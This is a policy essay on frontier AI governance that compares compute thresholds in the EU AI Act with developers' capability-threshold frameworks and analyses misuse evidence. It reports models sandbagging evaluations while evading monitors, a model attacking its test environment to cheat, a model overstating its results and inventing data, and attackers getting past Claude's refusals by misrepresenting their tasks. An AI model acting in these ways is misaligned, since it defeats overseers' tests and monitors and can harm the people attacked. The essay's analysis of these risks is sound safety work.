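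The revenue test spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but it also exempts a small company with a very capable model from the heaviest duties. The EU has no such test, though the Code lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways.

California's law also covers a narrower range of dangers. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, or a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This list omits mass manipulation. On its face, it also omits cyberattacks that a person directs closely with a model's help, which the European Code would cover as cyber offence.

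### Compute as a proxy for capability

The case for sorting models by training compute is mostly practical. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) summarises this case before criticising it. Training compute correlates with performance, at least for large language models, and developers can measure it objectively and early, while outsiders can verify it. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a trained model and considerable skill, and a poor test may miss an ability. Compute works best for deciding which models to examine more closely. The Act uses it in roughly this way, since the duties in Article 55 include that closer examination.

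Meyers and colleagues still doubt that training compute is a good enough proxy. They warn that companies and authorities may focus on counting compute, or on getting around the count, instead of on whether a model is dangerous. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters, though the think tank that published it says the supporters bear no responsibility for its contents.

One weakness is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs. Suppose a rival company uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a new 70-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10^23 operations, and training the new model takes 4.2 × 10^23. The total is about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly an eighth of the threshold, even counting the compute used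 to generate the synthetic data. The new model would probably be weaker overall, but it could come close to the larger model on the tasks the answers covered, including any dangerous ones.

The European Commission's guidelines close part of this gap. According to Meyers and colleagues, a smaller model that the original provider distils counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the provider cannot escape its duties by shrinking its own model. This does not apply when another company distils the model. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that modify someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases.

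Efficient design can also keep a capable model below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet Meyers and colleagues cite V3 and its successor R1 as examples of very high performance at relatively low cost. The Commission could designate such a model, but the presumption based on compute would not apply to it.

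Later training also weakens compute as a proxy for capability. After the first large run, developers now put a lot of work into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This computation counts towards the legal total, but it may improve the model much more per operation than the first run did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI development, found in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. It attributed the drop to heavier investment in later training on a smaller model, and expected it to be temporary.

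Epoch's finding is a weaker objection to the European presumption than it might seem, because both models were probably above 10^25 operations and the Act would have put them in the same class anyway. It is mainly evidence against using compute to rank models near the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 is more vulnerable, because a developer's best model could fall below it if the developer learns to build better models with less computation.

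The presumption also leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning, or tries a problem a hundred times and keeps the best attempt, can solve problems that it fails when it answers at once. This extra computation doesn't count towards the training total. The Code partly makes up for the omission by recognising that risk assessments should consider the computing resources available when people use the model, but this only helps with models already in the class.

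The threshold can also catch too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. In July 2025 they warned that the threshold might soon cover much more than the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would be above it within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, making it quicker to contest the presumption, or adding criteria based on capability.

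Meyers and colleagues consider the number of users a better simple measure, because it does not favour one technology over another and is harder to game. It would suit risks that grow with the number of people exposed, such as mass manipulation. It would work badly for biological weapons, since one capable user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can count users before release. Meyers and colleagues also expect compute to matter less as the AI Office gains experience and can judge capabilities more directly. That seems plausible for models that come to the Office's attention, but the Office would still need an easy way to find them.

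### How uncertain is the category?

Carey also argues that lawmakers used the term "systemic risk" to stand in for their uncertainty about general-purpose models, and so wrote that uncertainty permanently into the law. A threshold based on past models doesn't identify the harm it is meant to prevent. He points out that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could be dangerous in critical infrastructure, and one trained with more could be harmless.

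His examples are fair, but the Act allows for both: the Commission can designate the first model, and the provider of the second can contest the presumption. He also goes too far in saying that the threshold offers no certainty in advance, because compute is one of the few things a developer can know before training begins. More of the uncertainty comes after a model enters the class, when somebody has to decide which risks are systemic and how much of each is acceptable.

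Carey thinks the Act leaves too many of these decisions to developers. Because they have the expertise, they may confine systemic risk to what they can measure. He cites the third draft of the Code, which listed risks to fundamental rights only as something for developers to consider. The final Code requires developers to consider these risks when identifying systemic risks, but none of its four specified risks is primarily about rights. Testing whether a model helps with a virus is difficult but possible. It is much less clear what experiment would measure a gradual loss of privacy, so developers with deadlines will tend to test for the virus risk instead.

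He also criticises the distinction between models and systems. A product can be low-risk under the first scheme and still pass on the risks of the very capable model it runs on. For example, a text-based companion chatbot might use the most persuasive model available. The gap is narrower than he suggests, because the model's provider must assess risks from the model's use, and the Code extends this assessment to the surrounding software that the provider can reasonably foresee. But the provider may know very little about the companion company's product, and its assessment will cover large-scale manipulation rather than the manipulation of a single customer.

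The best argument for an open category is that the alternatives could be worse. A closed list of dangers written in 2021, when the Commission first proposed the Act, would have predated ChatGPT. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. One of Carey's examples also shows why rules based on uncertain science need a way to change. The EU once regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the theory because catching the larger fish had weakened the genetic stock.

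Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. The Commission has said that it could adjust the number or add more thresholds. But the consolidated text of July 2026, a year after the chairs' warning, still has the original figure of 10^25.

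## Capability thresholds in developers' own policies

Developers' own policies classify models by their dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. These capabilities are closer to what people fear, but they are much harder to measure than training compute.

### From a feared event to a release decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different terms for much the same procedure. For biological weapons, it goes roughly like this:

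1. The developer writes a threat model, an account of how someone could cause severe harm. For example, a small group with some laboratory training wants to grow a known pathogen but lacks the practical skill, and turns to an AI model for help.
2. It sets a threshold, which describes the ability a model would need for the group to succeed.
3. It chooses proxy tests of related skills that are safe to test, such as finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure.
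4. It runs the tests while trying to bring out the most the model can do. Testers call this effort elicitation.
5. Experts weigh the scores together with other evidence and judge whether the model has reached the threshold.
6. If it has, or might have, the developer adds the safeguards that its policy attaches to the threshold, and tests them.
7. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

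Proxy tests are necessary because nobody can give novices the model and wait to see whether they produce a weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests come first. For biology, they cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that exceeds it may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

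The judgement in step 5 is difficult because proxies for the same danger can give conflicting results. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 57.8% on one biology test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. On another it scored 61.6%, lower than the 67.6% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has no formula for combining such results and describes its decision as a holistic judgement.

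That judgement is important because a model that reaches none of the thresholds needs no special safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers such a model acceptable to develop and release, on the ground that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm.

### What a low score can rule out

A test score records what a model did under the testers' conditions. The model might do more with better tools, better prompts or more attempts, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability.

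A simple sketch shows why this matters. Suppose we could place a model's ability on a single scale, with the threshold at T. Testers observe a score s. The true ability, c, is at least s, and it exceeds s by no more than g, the most that a determined outsider could add through better elicitation:

s ≤ c ≤ s + g

There are then three possibilities:

- If s is at or above T, the model has reached the threshold.
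- If s + g is below T, the testers can rule the threshold out.
- If s is below T but s + g is not, they cannot rule it out.

Whether a test score rules out a capability threshold depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the model scores 45. If the testers asked each question only once, the model's true ability might be as much as 25 points higher, at 70, which is above the threshold. If they spent weeks on tools, prompts and repeated attempts, it might be at most 5 points higher, at 50, which would rule the threshold out.

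In practice, nobody knows g exactly, and a proxy test does not measure the ability directly. A model could answer every question about laboratory work correctly and still be of little use to a novice who cannot hold a pipette steady. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them does not establish that it has.

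To keep g small, testers have to work about as hard as the people they worry about. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). If a developer plans to publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. SecureBio left refused questions out of Astra's scores, because a model may refuse a question it could answer.

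Developers also have to allow for progress between assessments. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In the sketch, this means keeping s + g far enough below T to leave room for several months of improvement.

The gap is probably smallest for AI research. Google DeepMind does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into using AI for AI research than it does, so it can treat its own rate of progress as evidence of what its models can do. That reasoning would not work for biological weapons, because the company has no weapons programme of its own to learn from.

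All this assumes that the model does its best in the tests rather than deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can sandbag undetected, not that it tends to. This ability still makes low scores harder to trust. For example, Astra scored 78% on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which was below the company's indicator for its High level of AI self-improvement. That score is good evidence that Astra is below the High level only if it was trying to fix the bugs. Under the Preparedness Framework, the remedy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes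 sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound, which amounts to choosing a larger g.

Once every new model scores close to the maximum on a test, the test can no longer show how far any of them is from the next threshold. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to assess High cyber capability because recent models scored this high.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had reached it. A developer in that position could instead wait for better tests.

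The main reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If the developer adds safeguards too early, it loses time and annoys some customers. If it adds them too late, somebody may already have used the model to cause a disaster, and a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, a 1% chance that such a model would lead to a disaster before the safeguards were ready, and $200 billion of damage if it did. The expected loss from waiting is:

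0.2 × 0.01 × $200 billion = $400 million

These figures are invented and leave out deaths, but they show why a delay of several weeks can be worthwhile even when the model is probably below the threshold. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold would have to stop and build them just when it most wanted to release the model.

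One drawback is that "cannot rule out" depends on the tests as much as on the model. A careful developer that admits its elicitation was weak has to take precautions, while an overconfident one with the same model and scores can declare it safe. The rule therefore works only if somebody checks the developer's estimate of g. It also becomes less informative as old tests stop being useful, because a developer without good tests can rule out very little.

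### What can become a threshold

A developer applies this procedure only to the dangers it has decided to track. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
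- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could cause it.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts five others in a lower class called research categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. One of these covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The danger from these weapons is severe, but it must also be measurable to meet the criteria. OpenAI says it cannot fully study this danger outside a classified setting because much of the necessary knowledge is classified.

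OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework but removed it from the second because it did not fit the criteria for tracked categories. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and it handles political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The framework's first version defined the Critical level as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. Such a model seems no less alarming than one that writes malware. But even very effective propaganda usually works slowly and alongside many other causes, so it is difficult to say which test score would indicate a risk of thousands of deaths.

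Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion and has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has also returned to the subject, because the European Code of Practice lists manipulation among its four specified risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes manipulation, but without the three tiers that the other risks have. OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

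There is a good case for criteria of this kind, because a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard, and a short list keeps a safety team working on the worst dangers. But a very serious danger can stay off the list because nobody has found a way to test for it. The last criterion is also more likely to cover sudden disasters than slow ones. A government that gradually takes over every office that could check it may do irremediable harm, but at no stage would it be obvious which model or ability to test. Wrongful refusals by the housing-benefit assistant more clearly fail the criteria, because officials could make the same mistakes without AI.

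### Three policies compared

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the policy versions METR listed in December 2025. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026; version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026. For each danger, it gives the thresholds that are easiest to compare.

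| Danger | Developer | Threshold | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. | Filters on dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from them, continual testing for ways around them, and security controls |
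| | OpenAI (High) | Compared with the tools of 2021, the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. | High-standard security, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before external release |
| | Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. | Security level 2+, and a safety case before external release |
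| Cyberattack | Anthropic | No comparable threshold | None tied to a cyber threshold |
| | OpenAI (High) | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| | Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. | Security level 2+, and a safety case before external release |
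| AI research | Anthropic | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. | Ambitious security research, logging and AI analysis of all critical development work, alignment assessments, and externally reviewed risk reports |
| | OpenAI (Critical) | The model can fully automate AI research. | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
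| | Google DeepMind | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it, and a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, devised for protecting model weights. Level 2+ is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

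The biological thresholds look alike but require different judgements. Anthropic's and OpenAI's describe whom the model helps and what those people could then do. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, so its assessors also have to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would succeed. Two teams could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached Google DeepMind's threshold.

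The policies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline accounts for gradual improvement. If each model had to give much more help than the last one to reach the threshold, a series of modest improvements could eventually enable novices to build a weapon without any single model reaching it. However, both companies may consider rivals' models when deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

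For AI research, the numbers differ a great deal. To explain what a doubling means, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 9. At twice the rate of progress, one year would bring two years' worth, or:

9^2 = 81

OpenAI offers two ways to recognise fully automated research. One is a research agent better than any human scientist. The other is an improvement on the scale of a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. With Anthropic's example as the baseline, progress at five times the normal speed for a year would multiply effective compute by:

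9^5 = 59,049

By this measure, a model would reach Anthropic's threshold much earlier. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, which a model reaches when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI's policy requires only stronger security.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second, higher biological threshold. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can use laboratory tools to make a threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic's covers a model that can replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon that could be at least as destructive as COVID-19. Google DeepMind instead added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would be significant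 but not severe. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

The companies also commit to their safeguards to different degrees. Anthropic separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It has mostly stopped specifying tests and safety levels in advance, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this is a weak commitment because the policy does not state how much assurance it requires.

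OpenAI's second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, lowers the amount of harm that counts as severe without lowering the capabilities that trigger its strongest precautions. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach. The new policy counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, while the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the new policy's second and third tiers for biology and cyberattack use almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

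### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at a Critical level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
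- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

Attacks that use flaws unknown to a program's makers are called zero-day exploits, since the makers have had no days to repair them.

In early August 2026, internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and cyber skills. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and not yet a classification. OpenAI nevertheless immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began to restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning and actions for signs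 of danger.

The framework goes further for a Critical model, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but some Astra training and testing was already continuing under the new controls.

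Whether this complied with the policy depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI could argue that its new controls were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. The wording allows this reading because it does not require OpenAI to publish a standard first. But on this reading, the company was writing the standard for Critical models while developing such a model, and outsiders had no earlier text to check it against.

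It is also hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the slowdown, because OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. The threshold had a clearer effect on monitoring. After 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools. It estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

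By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to drop the qualifier "cannot rule out", and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI did not rely mainly on that score because it suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

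The strongest evidence came from tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's protections, though the experts found that the browser build tested lacked some of the usual defences. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

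Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, which may account for part of the difference.

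OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still short of the threshold, since one browser and one operating system are not, on a strict reading, "many" critical systems. It deserves some credit for not doing so. Still, the designation restricted OpenAI less than it might have, because the company announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had also restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days earlier.

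The safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account monitoring are meant to catch some of the rest. The framework gives no figure for judging whether these safeguards are enough.

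To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to low capability scores.

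OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work. The Critical designation therefore restricted what most customers could do with Astra but did not prevent its release.

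OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under the process described there, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

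## Misuse above and below the thresholds

The case for capability thresholds as a defence against misuse depends on four premises:

1. Catastrophic misuse requires an ability that few people have but a model could supply.
2. Tests reveal this ability before the developer releases the model.
3. Safeguards at the point of access, such as refusals, filters and account bans, keep malicious users away from it.
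4. Malicious users cannot get a comparable model without those safeguards.

If all four are true, a developer that follows its policy can release a very capable model without making a catastrophe much more likely. If the ability is already common, or no model can supply it, the safeguards achieve little. If the tests miss the ability, the developer doesn't add the safeguards. If users can get around the safeguards, or an equally capable model is available without them, malicious users still get the ability.

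Small weaknesses add up. Suppose the tests, the safeguards and the lack of an alternative each have an 80% chance of holding against a particular attacker. If these chances are independent, all three hold only about half the time:

0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

Stopping half of all attackers would still be worth a great deal, so the premises do not have to be perfectly true.

### Novices in a laboratory

Making biological weapons is the standard example of a scarce ability, because growing a virus takes practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI models can make up for a lack of that skill.

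The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and few had much experience of biology. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or gave them a protocol. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

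The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus used is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

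Too few people finished the core sequence for this comparison to show much, so after the trial Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The benefit does not seem to multiply from task to task. Three successive gains of 1.42 would make finishing the core sequence almost three times as likely, but the estimate for the sequence was only 1.32.

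People with models tended to get further before failing than people without them. A larger share of those with models succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

These results are evidence against the fear that the models of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a virologist, but weaker evidence that models give no dangerous help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over it.

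Some of the obstacles may also be temporary. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded a photograph for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and far more capable models have come out since. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

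A defender of thresholds can accept all this, because the trial shows that the ability was still scarce in 2025, as the first premise requires, and thresholds are meant to detect when that changes. The result is also relevant to Anthropic's threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training, because about four in five participants came from scientific or technical fields.

### Attacks on simulated networks

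In cybersecurity, the skill and time of expert hackers are scarce. A model can supply these more directly than it can supply laboratory skill, because cyberattacks take place on computers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' cyber capabilities with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to get from a foothold in a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

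A month later, the journalist Kumail Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a model from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was the second to complete one of the institute's full simulations.

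These ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Criminals can choose targets that are not well defended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passenger records. Anthropic writes that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators.

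The first premise therefore holds better for some attacks than for others. Bringing down a well-protected power grid probably still takes rare skill, but stealing data from a company with ordinary security takes much less skill than it used to. Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that they are meant for attacks like the one on the power grid, but this leaves the airline passengers dependent on other rules.

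### Finding the ability in time

Developers would most like to have evidence from this kind of laboratory trial before releasing a model, but it takes too long. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had replaced most of the tested models. Companies that release a new model every few months have to rely mainly on quicker proxy tests.

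Capability tests can overstate the danger. In biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. Yet access to models that already scored very well on such tests did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks. A novice may spend a week following bad advice that an expert would recognize as wrong and respond to with a better question.

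Tests can also understate the danger because testers have limited budgets. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. An attempt of that size with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, which a government or criminal gang could easily afford. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

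The best reply is that the policies don't need tests to reveal a dangerous ability, as the second premise assumes. They can work as long as the tests fail to rule the ability out and the developer then acts as if the model had it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The trial suggests that those safeguards may have come early, which is a less harmful mistake than adding them too late.

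This reply only works for abilities that somebody thought to test, and only if the tests resemble real attacks. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, the attackers used mostly standard, publicly available hacking tools. The new part was the software that let many copies of a model operate those tools together. A test in which one copy wrote one piece of malicious code would have missed most of the danger. Cyber ranges are closer to real attacks because a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

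Developers are sometimes cautious even when no formal threshold requires it. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics, who thought the company was exaggerating, pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If the sceptics are right about the scores, two developers made different release decisions for models with similar abilities.

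### Safeguards under attack

The 2025 espionage campaign is the best-documented case of a skilled group getting past a developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

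The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one theft from a database, the model worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but the group got around this by misrepresenting the purpose of the tasks.

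Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also found that Claude had often overstated its successes and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

All of this comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check the 80 to 90% estimate. The company has some interest in appearing vigilant and in its models appearing capable. But it also admits, against its own interest, that its safeguards failed to prevent several break-ins at important organisations.

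Either side can cite the case as evidence. The refusals failed, but monitoring eventually worked, which was possible only because the attackers were using a model on Anthropic's own servers. How much monitoring helps depends on the kind of misuse. An espionage campaign needs continued access, so banning the accounts cuts it short, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may have everything they need before anyone reads the logs.

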